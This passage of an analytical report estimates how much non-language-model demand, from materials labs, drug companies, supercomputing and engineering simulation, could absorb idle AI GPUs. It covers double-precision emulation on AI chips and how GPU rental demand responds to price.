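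Robots could speed up the laboratory work. In 2023 the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, tried to make 58 compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Its team reported that it made 41 of them in 17 days. At that pace, one such laboratory would need about 300 years to try all 380,000 of GNoME's stable candidates.

Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the measurements of the 41 compounds in 2024 and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new material. They argued that its software had misidentified some samples and that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds. DFT searches usually assume that every atom has a fixed place in a regular pattern, but in real crystals two elements often share the same places at random. A predicted "new" ordered crystal can therefore turn out to be a known disordered one.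 Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, replied that the aim was to show what an automated laboratory could do, and accepted that a human expert could analyse the samples better.

GNoME drew similar criticism. Materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of its stable structures and found little evidence of any that were new, credible and useful. Neither dispute shows that the predictions are worthless, since a stable compound can be real without being useful. But the number of predicted crystals is a poor measure of progress, and buying GPUs to predict more would not help much.

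Some AI researchers have drawn the same conclusion and are building laboratories. Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, co-founded Periodic Labs with Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of GNoME's developers. Fedus argues that AI advanced quickly in mathematics because a computer can check a proof, while only an experiment can show whether a material works (机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026)). The company's first model, from September 2026, has about a trillion parameters. It interprets X-ray measurements of crystals, the step where critics say the A-Lab's software went wrong.

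### What drug companies and start-ups have bought

Eli Lilly in October 2025, Roche in March 2026 and Bristol Myers Squibb in July 2026 each claimed to own the drug industry's most powerful computer, according to *Why Big Pharma is chasing the industry's most-powerful supercomputer* (Pecci, 2026). The table compares their machines with two from 2024 by speed at 8-bit precision.

| Owner | Announced | GPUs | H100-equivalents |
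|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion | May 2024 | 504 of the H100's generation | 500 |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation and Danish state fund | October 2024 | 1,528 of the H100's generation | 1,500 |
| Eli Lilly | October 2025 | 1,016 B300s | 2,300 |
| Roche | March 2026 | over 3,500 Blackwells | 8,100 |
| Bristol Myers Squibb | July 2026 | 576 Rubins | 5,100 |

Roche keeps 2,176 of its GPUs on its own premises and rents the rest in the cloud (Roche, 2026). The Bristol Myers figure comes from NVIDIA's *Bristol Myers Squibb Building Life Science Industry's Most Advanced AI Factory*, which describes eight systems with 72 GPUs each. Roche's on-premises GPUs are about as fast as 5,000 H100s in both 8-bit and 16-bit calculations. The new Bristol Myers system about matches that speed at 8 bits but equals only 2,300 H100s at 16 bits.

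Some of the demand for these GPUs comes from language models. Roche plans to use its GPUs for conversational AI, factory planning and medical images as well as drug research. Bristol Myers wants its scientists to request predictions in plain English and hand work to software agents.

Bristol Myers offers the best evidence that drug companies are short of computing. Erin Davis, a vice-president at the company, called its existing cluster "saturated", partly because the company is training its own models. In Reuters' *Bristol Myers buys Nvidia's latest AI computing system for drug research* (2026), the company's chief research officer said that teams that could once work through 10 potential drugs could now work through dozens. AI had also cut the time needed to make medicines for trials by 20–30%. But the existing cluster was about three years old, and when a colleague asked whether Davis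 could fill the new one, Davis replied, "Just give us time". Christian Hein, a consultant whom Swissinfo interviewed, doubted that the purchases would easily translate into use, and said that boards are pressing every chief executive to have an AI strategy.

Science start-ups have published fewer details about their computers. Periodic Labs began with $300 million, and the British materials company CuspAI has raised $450 million (Dina, 2026, *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push*). At the earlier price of $50,000 per GPU, the combined $750 million would buy 15,000 GPUs, equal to about 34,500 H100s if each were as fast as a B300. Both companies also have to pay for staff, and Periodic Labs for a laboratory, so the real number must be much lower. The largest published plan is from the Biohub, a non-profit funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, which aims to have 10,000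 GPUs by 2028.

The five machines in the table together have about as much computing power as 17,500 H100s, less than 0.1% of what chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. At $50,000 each, Roche's 3,500 GPUs would cost $175 million, an amount NVIDIA earns from data-centre products in under four hours.

Roche could afford many more. Spread over four years, $175 million is about 0.3% of its research spending. If ten companies of Roche's size each owned ten times as many GPUs as Roche does now, they would have about 800,000 H100-equivalents, or 4% of what chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Each would spend only about 3% of its research budget on them. To justify even that, the companies would need either laboratories that could test far more candidates or predictions accurate enough to replace experiments.

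## Supercomputing and engineering simulation, and whether language-model chips can do it

Wan and colleagues ran their drug-binding simulations on 5,000 GPUs, less than a seventh of Frontier, a US government supercomputer. Governments have bought supercomputers for decades to study nuclear weapons, fusion and the climate, and companies run smaller simulations of cars, aircraft and chips. Idle language-model hardware may be poorly suited to this work, because many simulations need double-precision (64-bit) arithmetic, which some of the newest AI chips do very slowly.

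### How many GPUs public supercomputers use

The TOP500 list ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year by speed on Linpack, a program that solves a large system of linear equations in double precision. In November 2026, 291 of the 500 machines used GPUs or other accelerators, and all 500 together reached 19.57 exaflops, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026).

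| Supercomputer | Main chips | Linpack speed, exaflops |
|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | 45,360 ordinary processors | 2.20 |
| El Capitan, US | about 45,000 AMD MI300As | 1.81 |
| Frontier, US | about 38,000 AMD MI250Xs | 1.35 |
| Aurora, US | about 64,000 Intel GPUs | 1.01 |
| JUPITER Booster, Germany | about 24,000 NVIDIA GH200s | 1.00 |

The list counts cores instead of chips. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists El Capitan with 11.34 million cores, and each MI300A chip has 252, so the machine has about 45,000 chips. The four GPU machines in the table have about 170,000 GPUs in total.

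South Korea's HANGANG, the fastest newcomer to the list, reaches 0.34 exaflops with 2,048 GPU nodes, according to *KISTI 6*. Each node has four GH200s, so each chip contributes about 42 trillion operations a second. At that rate, a rough estimate is that 470,000 GH200s could match all 500 machines on the list. A GH200 is about as fast as an H100, so that is 2.3% of the computing power chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

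Counting machines without GPUs as GPUs inflates this estimate. It also includes many cloud and telecom machines that do no real scientific computing, as Morgan (2026) points out in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*. But some owners never submit results, and Morgan knows of two unlisted Chinese machines with peak speeds of 1.5 and 2.05 exaflops. Even if unlisted machines doubled the total, it would be under 5% of what chipmakers had sold.

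One large data centre for language models has more computing power than all the machines on the list combined. A gigawatt cluster such as Meta's Prometheus would hold about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, at the 0.9 kilowatts each calculated from Tesla's figures. LineShine, the world's fastest public supercomputer, draws only 42.2 megawatts, according to Associated Press' *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest* (2026).

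But the comparison depends heavily on the number format. If the gigawatt cluster used only B300s, its peak double-precision speed would be about 0.6 exaflops, less than JUPITER's measured speed.

Public supercomputers also add little to sales of new chips. Only 27 machines on the November list were new, the fewest ever, according to TOP500 (2026). The combined speed of the 500 machines rose by 4.4% in six months, equivalent to adding about 20,000 GH200s. That pace would add 40,000 a year, or 0.3% of the H100-equivalents that buyers added in 2025, though replacing old machines takes some further chips. Morgan blames budgets more than technology for the slow growth. The list's organisers say that new hardware is going to AI clusters instead, 翁 (2026) reports in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*.

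Recent government orders are small by the AI industry's standards. The US Department of Energy has a $1 billion deal with AMD for two machines, and the first, Lux, entered the November TOP500 list in 14th place (Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). If the whole sum went on GPUs at $50,000 each, it would buy 20,000. Asia Business Daily's *Jensen Huang's Gift Could Change the Game* described plans for 260,000 GPUs in South Korea, which the newspaper expected to lift Samsung, Hyundai, SK and Naver up the rankings.

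### Simulation in industry

Programs simulate the air flowing around a car much as they simulate the weather, but with far smaller cells. To test whether a bridge or engine part will bend or break, a program divides it into small pieces and finds the positions of the pieces where all the forces balance. That means solving a system of equations with millions of unknowns.

Chip designers simulate the currents in small circuits in a similar way, but they also have to check a whole chip's logic by following its signals through billions of clock cycles. Much of this checking still runs on ordinary processors because only some of the signals change in each cycle, in a pattern that is hard to predict.

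Companies rarely publish how many GPUs they use for simulation, but we can estimate the number from the work involved. Suppose a simulation of a car has 300 million cells and 100,000 steps, and moves 1,000 bytes to or from memory for each cell at each step. An H100 running at half its peak memory speed would finish it in about five hours. If 1,000 companies each ran 200 of these a week, they would keep about 6,000 H100s busy. Halving the width of the cells in every direction would multiply the work by 16, as in a weather model, so the same companies would need about 95,000 H100s, which is still only 0.5% of what chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

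Software spending suggests a much higher ceiling. Ansys, a leading maker of engineering simulation software, had revenue of about $2.5 billion in 2024. If companies spent ten times that on all simulation and chip-design software, and the same amount on GPUs to run it, they would buy $25 billion of GPUs a year, about 5% of NVIDIA's current sales. Actual GPU spending is probably far lower, because much of this software runs on ordinary processors.

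### Why long simulations need precise arithmetic

Computers round most results to fit the number format, and these tiny errors can grow large over a long simulation. Suppose a metal part starts at 300 kelvin and warms by 0.00001 degrees per step. Near 300, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00003 apart, so the computer rounds each new temperature back to 300. After a million steps, the part should be 10 degrees warmer, but the simulated temperature is still 300. In double precision (64-bit), the total rounding error would be less than a ten-millionth of a degree.

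Some problems also magnify existing errors. The condition number measures this magnification, and each factor of ten in it can remove about one digit of accuracy. A part that joins stiff steel to soft rubber might have a condition number of 100 million, enough to lose eight digits. That would leave eight of a double-precision number's 16 digits, but a 32-bit number has only about seven, so the answer could be meaningless.

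In simulations of turbulent flow, rounding errors grow until the details of the result are wrong, and even double precision only delays this. If errors double every 1,000 steps, an error in the seventh digit grows as large as the result after about 23,000 steps, and one in the sixteenth digit after about 53,000. But an engineer usually wants the average drag on a car, which can be accurate even when the position of each swirl of air is wrong. This is one reason ECMWF can forecast the weather with 32-bit numbers.

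Sixteen-bit numbers are much riskier. Atmospheric pressure is about 101,000 pascals, which exceeds the common 16-bit format's maximum of 65,504. *A differentiable software suite for accelerated simulation of turbulent flows* (2026) warns of this kind of overflow, but also notes that halving the number of bits doubles how many values a chip can fetch per second.

### Where double-precision speed fell

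Language models don't use double precision, so chip designers have given more of each chip to low-precision circuits. The table shows peak double-precision speeds for successive data-centre GPUs, using the matrix circuits where they are faster. The H200, B200 and Rubin figures come from *Ride the Wave, Build the Future* (Dongarra, Reed and Gannon, 2026), and most of the MI355X and MI455X figures come from *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026).

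| GPU | Double precision, trillion operations a second | Memory speed, terabytes a second | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 19.5 | 2.0 | 10 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 67 | 4.8 | 14 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 40 | 8 | 5 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 1.25 | 8 | 0.16 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 33 | 22 | 1.5 |
| AMD MI300X | 163 | 5.3 | 31 |
| AMD MI355X | 79 | 8 | 10 |
| AMD MI455X | 5 | 23.3 | 0.2 |

NVIDIA made its biggest cut to double-precision speed with the B300, and AMD made its biggest with the MI455X. NVIDIA partly reversed its cut with Rubin, but Rubin is still only half as fast as the H200 at double precision.

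Chipmakers can argue that science loses little, because memory speed limits most simulations. Supercomputers do run far below their Linpack speed on such work. On HPCG, a benchmark that resembles many simulations more closely than Linpack does, El Capitan reached 17.4 petaflops, about 1% of its Linpack speed (TOP500's *HPCG* (2025)). LineShine also reached about 1%, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

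But arithmetic becomes the bottleneck if a chipmaker cuts double-precision capacity too far. In a simple simulation of heat spreading through a grid, the program updates each cell from its six neighbours and does about half an operation per byte of data moved. The B300's memory could supply enough data for 4 trillion operations a second, but its double-precision circuits can do only 1.25 trillion.

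Świrydowicz and colleagues at AMD measured 131 parts of 11 scientific programs and benchmarks on AMD's MI350X and MI355X, and found that memory speed limited most of the parts. They project that slow arithmetic would limit about 50 of them on Rubin and about 100 on the MI455X. The B300 does even fewer operations per byte than the MI455X, so slow arithmetic would probably limit even more of them on that chip.

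### How to emulate double precision

The Ozaki scheme, named after the mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki, builds a precise matrix multiplication out of many imprecise ones. It works like long multiplication on paper. Suppose a calculator can only multiply two-digit numbers and the task is 1,234 × 5,678:

1. Split each number into slices that the calculator can handle. 1,234 becomes 12 and 34, and 5,678 becomes 56 and 78.
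2. Multiply every slice of one number by every slice of the other. This gives 12 × 56 = 672, 12 × 78 = 936, 34 × 56 = 1,904 and 34 × 78 = 2,652.
3. Shift each product to its proper place and add them up. 6,720,000 + 93,600 + 190,400 + 2,652 = 7,006,652, which is exact.

A GPU does the same with whole matrices. The software first puts the numbers in each row or column on a common scale, then cuts them into 8-bit slices. These slices form several low-precision matrices, which the Tensor Cores multiply quickly.

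Double precision usually takes seven or eight slices. Eight slices would require 64 matrix multiplications, but the software can skip those that affect only the last digits. Ordinary 8-bit slices each use one bit for a plus or minus sign, although the whole number needs only one sign. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use the redundant sign bits for data, which reduces the slices from eight to seven and the arithmetic by 22%.

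A newer version, Ozaki II, uses remainders instead of slices. To multiply 12 by 17, for example, it can work with the remainders after division by 7, 8 and 9:

| | Divided by 7 | Divided by 8 | Divided by 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Remainder of 17 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Remainder of their product | 1 | 4 | 6 |

The only number below 504 (7 × 8 × 9) that leaves the remainders 1, 4 and 6 is 204, the correct answer. This method needs only one small multiplication per divisor. Double precision takes about 15 or 16 divisors, so it needs about that many matrix multiplications.

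Programmers first adapted the Ozaki scheme to GPUs' 16-bit circuits and later to their 8-bit integer circuits, but NVIDIA has cut back the integer circuits too. Rubin does 250 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second, compared with the B200's 4,500 trillion. Programmers have therefore turned to 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8), which newer AI chips still process very quickly. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) showed that this is feasible.

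### Measured speed, accuracy and failures

Świrydowicz and colleagues compared Ozaki II emulation with the chips' own double-precision circuits on three GPUs. The table gives speeds in trillions of operations a second, with the chip's own circuits first and emulation second. Emulation used FP8 on the GB300 and 8-bit integers on the other two. The GB300 figures are for one B300-type GPU.

| Rows and columns in each matrix | AMD MI355X | NVIDIA B200 | NVIDIA GB300 |
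|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 38 → 7 | 27 → 8 | 1.1 → 4.6 |
| 4,096 | 66 → 66 | 35 → 74 | 1.1 → 31 |
| 32,768 | 66 → 134 | 36 → 127 | 1.1 → 74 |

Emulation therefore makes the GB300 about 67 times as fast on very large matrices, and slightly faster than an H100's theoretical peak. With smaller matrices, splitting the numbers and reassembling the results takes most of the time. The matrix size also has to suit the hardware. On the MI355X, going from 4,096 rows and columns to 4,097 slowed some emulated multiplications by more than 25%, but slowed multiplications on the chip's own circuits by less than 5%.

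Emulation also takes a lot of memory. Three matrices with 40,960 rows and columns fill 37.5 gigabytes in double precision, but emulation raised the total to about 120 gigabytes. The B200 ran out of memory at this size. *EmuGEMM* (Lu, Maeder and colleagues, 2026) reduced memory traffic by keeping intermediate results on the chip. For matrices of complex numbers, it ran up to 5.5 times as fast as NVIDIA's standard double-precision routine on a Blackwell GPU.

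Emulation was accurate in ordinary cases, and with enough divisors its results stayed close to native ones even for matrices with extremely high condition numbers. It also gave identical answers on all three GPUs, while native calculation did not.

Emulation failed when a matrix mixed very large and very small numbers. Świrydowicz and colleagues multiplied each column of one matrix by a random power of two and divided the matching row of the other by the same amount, which should leave the product unchanged. The chips' own circuits passed this test, but emulation became less accurate as the range of numbers grew and failed badly once the factors reached about 17 billion. This happens because all the numbers in a row share one scale. If a row contains both 1,000,000 and 0.001, slices with a total of eight digits preserve the large number but lose the small one.

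Schwarz and colleagues, who work for NVIDIA, wrote software to catch this. It checks how widely the numbers vary, adds slices if necessary, and falls back on the chip's double-precision circuits if emulation would need too many slices. These checks added less than 10% to the running time, and emulation was still up to 2.3 times as fast as native arithmetic on a GB200. On a B300, though, a fallback could make a large multiplication dozens of times slower.

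A whole program also speeds up less than its matrix multiplications do, because it includes other steps. On one of NVIDIA's workstation-class GPUs for servers, Schwarz and colleagues sped up matrix multiplication by up to 13.2 times, but a common method for solving equations by at most 3.7 times.

### Whether science has to adapt to AI chips

Scientists used to influence chip design because they bought the earliest and largest machines. Dongarra and colleagues argue that this influence is gone and that scientific computing has become "a specialized, policy-driven niche" that uses hardware made for a much larger market. Hyperscalers now design many of the most advanced chips themselves and often reserve the newest ones for their own AI teams and a few partners.

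They conclude that scientists must adapt their methods to the chips that AI companies buy, using high precision only where it matters. One such method is iterative refinement. To solve 3x = 1, a low-precision calculation might give 0.33. In high precision, 3 × 0.33 is 0.01 short of 1, so the chip solves 3x = 0.01 in low precision and adds the result, 0.0033, to get 0.3333. Each pass adds correct digits, while the low-precision circuits still do most of the arithmetic.

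But Dongarra and colleagues don't think adapting is enough. They also want governments to pay for new designs that use about a hundredth of the energy per reliable result.

Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs Japan's RIKEN Center for Computational Science, is much more optimistic about AI chips. In *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026), he argues that emulation can do most of the matrix-like work in science, including in programs that wait for memory. If the chip creates and combines the slices without sending them back to memory, it can do the extra arithmetic while it waits for data. By this model, emulation could reach about 135 trillion double-precision operations a second on a B300 and 473 trillion on Rubin.

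Matsuoka concedes some exceptions. The clearest is the three-dimensional Fourier transform, which many materials and turbulence programs use to break a pattern in space into waves. On a B300, emulation would take five to seven times the minimum time set by memory speed, though it would still be faster than the chip's own double precision. Some calculations with sparse matrices, which consist mostly of zeros, would run better on the chip's double-precision circuits for now.

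Świrydowicz and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, estimating that emulation can help less than 10% of scientific computing. Ten of their eleven programs and benchmarks did not spend most of their time multiplying large matrices. But this figure depends heavily on the choice of programs and doesn't reflect how much computer time each kind of program uses in practice. AMD also has a commercial reason to defend double precision, because it plans to sell the MI430X, a chip with fast double-precision circuits, from 2027.

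The two sides disagree mainly about software that doesn't fully exist yet. Świrydowicz and colleagues tested emulation as a replacement for ordinary matrix multiplication, while Matsuoka assumes that programmers will rebuild other calculations around it. NVIDIA's engineers found that an early version of Matsuoka's model left out the work of splitting the numbers, and the revised model hasn't yet been fully checked against measurements. AMD's measurements are the better guide for anyone planning to reuse idle chips in the next few years, though Matsuoka could still be right about what the same chips will do later.

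Low-precision methods already work well in several fields, including weather forecasting and molecular dynamics. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) also reports successes in linear algebra, but says the gains often come from moving less data rather than from faster arithmetic. It warns that many programming languages are poor at detecting the errors that low precision can cause.

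Science still has some influence over chip design. *TOP500 at ISC'26* (Cozma, 2026) reports that China built LineShine without access to American GPUs, using its own processor, which does 60.3 trillion double-precision operations a second. That is nearly as fast as an H100 and about 48 times as fast as a B300. The MI430X and NVIDIA's Rubin HPC also suggest that chipmakers still consider scientists worth serving. However, these chips compete with idle B300s, because laboratories that can afford them have less reason to rewrite their software for B300s.

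### Networks, software and security

A simulation too large for one GPU has to be split into blocks of cells, with one block on each GPU. After every step, each GPU exchanges the values at the edges of its block with its neighbours. About 0.6% of the cells are at the edges in a block of 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000, compared with about 6% in a block of 100 × 100 × 100, so GPUs with smaller blocks spend more of their time communicating. Clusters built to train language models have very fast networks and should handle this well. Clusters built only to run trained models may have slower links between servers, in which case they would suit many small simulations better than one large one.

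Software is a bigger obstacle. The 209 machines on the TOP500 list without accelerators run programs written for ordinary processors, and these programs can't use a GPU until someone rewrites at least the slowest parts. Rewriting only part of a program limits the speedup. If a GPU runs 90% of a program 20 times as fast and the other 10% stays on the processor, the whole program runs only about seven times as fast. Dongarra and colleagues report that much scientific software is "effectively frozen" on older designs, because research teams have short-term funding and can't risk rewriting it for hardware that may change again.

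Moving the data is usually manageable. A petabyte, or a million gigabytes, takes about 22 hours to cross a 100-gigabit-per-second link, and researchers can often analyse the results where they are stored. Secrecy can rule out moving the work, however. The US government uses El Capitan for nuclear weapons research, which it can't simply transfer to a former chatbot data centre. Companies are more flexible, and Roche already rents part of its GPU capacity in the cloud.

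### Chips built for one kind of model

Some language-model hardware is much less flexible than a GPU. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips can run many kinds of neural network, and Google trained its own AI weather and protein models on TPUs. But these chips lack fast double-precision circuits, and software written for NVIDIA's CUDA does not run on them directly. *Ascend to Science* (2026) explores how far Huawei's Ascend AI chips can be used for work other than AI, drawing on earlier work that emulated 32-bit matrix multiplication with Ascend's 16-bit circuits.

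More specialised chips would be harder to reuse. In 2024 the start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip designed to run only transformers. Such a chip might run a transformer-based recommender or robot model, if it supports the model's exact operations and size, but not a fluid simulation. A chip with one model's parameters built permanently into its circuits would be worthless once nobody wanted that model.

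### Which uses could move

The table shows which work could move to a data centre full of H100s or B300s. "Unchanged" applies only if the software already runs on NVIDIA GPUs. Waymo's training software, for example, would need adapting because it runs on TPUs.

| Use | H100s | B300s | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommenders, image and video generation | Unchanged | Unchanged | Enough memory for large embedding tables |
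| Training models for cars and robots | Unchanged | Unchanged | |
| Running robot models remotely | Unchanged | Unchanged | A reliable connection |
| AI weather forecasting, protein structure prediction | Unchanged | Unchanged | Newer chips speed up protein models very little |
| Molecular dynamics | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged | Some steps need double precision |
| Physics-based weather and climate models | Often need rewriting | Often need rewriting | Weather services want their own machines for daily forecasts |
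| Fluid flow | Unchanged if a GPU version exists | Rewriting, unless 32-bit is enough | |
| Structures, quantum calculations for materials | Often need rewriting | Rewriting, with emulation | Double precision |
| Checking a chip's logic | Rewriting, with uncertain gains | Rewriting, with uncertain gains | Irregular calculations |
| Realistic rendering, cloud gaming | Poor fit | Poor fit | Few graphics circuits |
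| Classified simulation | Not at all | Not at all | A secure site |
| Computers inside cars and robots | Not at all | Not at all | Low power, small size |

Recommenders and video generation, the largest known or potential uses outside language models, are also among the easiest to move to language-model chips. Most of the work that would need rewriting is simulation, which is small by comparison, so the chips' poor double precision would only slightly reduce the other demand that idle chips could serve.

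The usefulness of idle chips for simulation itself would depend heavily on their age. Language-model companies would probably give up their oldest and least energy-efficient GPUs first. Many of those would be H100s, which are over 50 times as fast as B300s in double precision.

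## How other users respond when computing gets cheaper

If language-model chips sat idle, their owners would have to find other customers, most obviously by cutting rental prices. How well that worked would depend on how much more computing other users buy when it gets cheaper.

### Price elasticity

Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, written here as e. It is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. If e is the same at every price, the quantity follows a simple formula:

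Q = Q₀ × (P / P₀)^(−e)

P₀ and Q₀ are the old price and quantity, and P and Q are the new ones. Spending is price times quantity, so it changes by a factor of (P / P₀)^(1−e). A lower price therefore reduces spending if e is below 1 and increases it if e is above 1.

Suppose other users rent a million GPU-hours at $2 each, and the price halves to $1.

| e | GPU-hours rented | Change in quantity | Spending | Change in spending |
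|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 million | 1.4 times | $1.4 million | 0.7 times |
| 1 | 2 million | 2 times | $2 million | unchanged |
| 2 | 4 million | 4 times | $4 million | 2 times |

In all three cases the price cut increases the number of GPUs in use, but owners earn more only in the last. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) proves that a price cut raises owners' earnings for any smooth demand curve, as long as the price elasticity of demand, e, stays above 1 over the whole price range.

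Optimists about AI spending often cite the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who observed in the 1860s that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, explain that greater efficiency raises total consumption only if demand is elastic, with an elasticity above 1.

### What GPUs rent for now

Rents were high and mostly rising for much of 2026. In May, NVIDIA reported that rents had risen 20% for the H100 and nearly 15% for the A100, a chip from 2020. In mid-October, an index of completed deals at AI clouds put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate across 36 listings was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The $2.74 figure is the better starting point for estimates because it reflects what customers paid.

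The newer B200 costs much more to rent. The data company Ornn recorded a rise from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour in the three months to early December, according to CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese news brief. Another firm, SemiAnalysis, found only a modest rise.

Signs of a glut have appeared at the same time. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in late November, and its December article *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who arrange such deals. Parekh reports that Anthropic has handed back rented chips and that SpaceX has cut its rent for Blackwell GPUs from $15.50 to about $11. He expects US curbs on Chinese companies' access to NVIDIA chips in Southeast Asia to free up more capacity.

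These reports don't necessarily contradict the indexes. SpaceX's reduced rent is still above Ornn's figure for the B200, and brokers may notice a change before it shows up in an average. It is too early to tell whether rents have peaked.

Long contracts are much cheaper than short ones. Huang said in October that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion to build and earns about $40 billion a year. *Adding It Up*, an investor's blog (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), compared that revenue with contracts disclosed by AI clouds and found that only commitments of a few months pay that much. The last column below converts the figures assuming that each GPU needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling.

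| | Per megawatt per year | Per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts of three to six months (CoreWeave) | about $40 million | about $9.10 |
| Three-year contracts (IREN) | over $20 million | over $4.60 |
| Five-year contracts (IREN, Nscale) | $9.7–18.7 million | $2.20–4.30 |
| Construction cost, spread over five years | $8.6–11.4 million | $2.00–2.60 |

Customers who commit for five years pay less than half the short-term price, which suggests both sides expect rents to fall. Some of the long contracts may also be cheap because they cover large orders or date from before this year's price increases. The cheapest contract barely covers the cost of construction, so the owner has little protection if the customer stops paying.

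### The floor under rents

A GPU's owner will keep renting it out as long as the rent covers the cost of running it, because switching it off would not recover the purchase price. The table gives a rough estimate for an H100 in a data centre with 20,000 of them.

| Running cost | Assumption | Cents per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.2 kilowatts, including a share of the server, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | 10 |
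| Cooling and electrical losses | A quarter of the power cost | 2 |
| Staff | 100 people at $150,000 a year each | 9 |
| Repairs and spare parts | 3% of a $25,000 purchase price a year | 9 |
| Total | | 30 |

At these costs, the owner would start switching machines off when the rent fell to around 30 cents, 89% below October's $2.74. That threshold would rise to about 40 cents if electricity cost 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. It could be lower for a while, since switching off a few servers saves power and repairs but not staff.

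Bankruptcies would not necessarily raise rents. If an owner can't repay its loans, the lenders can sell the GPUs cheaply to a company that has less debt and can afford to charge less.

Newer chips have a lower price floor for the same amount of computing. A B300 that uses 2 kilowatts costs 16 cents an hour in electricity and does as much 8-bit arithmetic as 2.3 H100s. That is 7 cents an hour per H100-equivalent, compared with 12 cents for an H100. In a long glut, owners would therefore tend to switch off their H100s first, except where H100s suit the work better than newer chips do.

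The floor also limits how many new users low prices can attract. If rents fell about ninefold, from $2.74 to 30 cents, other users would buy only three times as many GPU-hours with an e of 0.5, and their spending would fall by two thirds. With an e of 1, they would buy nine times as many for the same money.

### Estimates from cloud services and language models

Nobody seems to have measured e for the matrix multiplication that GPUs mostly do. The closest studies that Hull and Sattath found cover virtual machines, portions of a server that cloud companies rent out. One estimated an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud in 2013. A recent one found averages between 0.63 and 0.94 for different groups of machines, with only one category of large customers slightly above 1. Another recent study found about 0.5.

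The newer estimates are probably more relevant, because cloud computing is no longer a novelty, but they could still be too high or too low for a GPU glut. They could be too high because when one type of machine gets cheaper, some customers switch to it from another type, which raises the measured elasticity without adding much to total computing. There would be less of this switching if all rental prices fell together. The estimates could also be too low, because a laboratory may need years to adapt its software and hire people, and a study of quick reactions would miss that part of the response.

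The price of language-model tokens fell sharply in 2026 as OpenAI and Anthropic competed for customers and cheaper open models improved. Use surged, but growth in spending slowed, according to *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026). Ara Kharazian, an economist at the business-payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the heaviest users were slowing their spending the most.

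This is weak evidence about e, since better models and new customers also change how many tokens people buy. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) tried to isolate the effect of price on tokens per request. Coding agents used 118,000 tokens per request in October 2026, up from 41,000 in March, while quality-adjusted prices fell. But the paper's statistical estimates differed on whether lower prices increased tokens per request. The effect of price is difficult to isolate because users send their hardest tasks to the most capable models.

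Other researchers have had to assume a value for how strongly demand responds to price. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) uses 0.2 to 0.7, on the grounds that computing is a small part of what AI services are worth. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) predicts that demand will respond strongly to price among independent developers, but hardly at all in self-driving cars, industrial robots and medical diagnosis. Such a weak response is plausible for running a finished model, because a robot has to make the same movements whatever a GPU costs, but less so for training, where a developer can usually find more experiments to run.

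### Queues and fixed budgets in research

Public research computers appear to have plenty of unmet demand. For 2014, scientists asked the US Department of Energy's INCITE programme for about 14 billion processor-core hours on its largest machines, and the programme granted 5.8 billion. Such programmes still regularly receive requests for more time than they have.

But successful applicants get the time free, so the requests show how much computing scientists would like at a price of zero. Some applicants probably also ask for more than they need because they expect to be granted less than they request. Even so, the requests came to only 2.4 times what INCITE granted. Scientists like these could use some idle GPUs, but the owners would earn nothing from it unless a government paid.

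When scientists do pay, they often have a fixed amount to spend. A group with $100,000 a year for computing can rent about 36,500 H100 GPU-hours at $2.74 each, or 73,000 at half the price. It does twice as much computing for the same money, so its e is exactly 1. ECMWF behaved similarly when it used a faster supercomputer to run a finer grid instead of saving the money. If a group moves some of the savings to salaries or instruments, its e drops below 1.

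Fixed budgets would therefore help to keep research spending on GPUs steady during a glut. They would not make it grow.

### What holds each use back

Cheaper GPUs make little difference to a project that spends most of its money on something else. In the earlier drug-screening example, running Boltz-2 accounted for about 14% of the combined cost of the screen and the laboratory work on difficult compounds. Halving the GPU price would make the project 7% cheaper. Even if drug companies responded to that saving with an elasticity of 2, they would start 15% more projects, and their spending on GPUs would fall by 42%.

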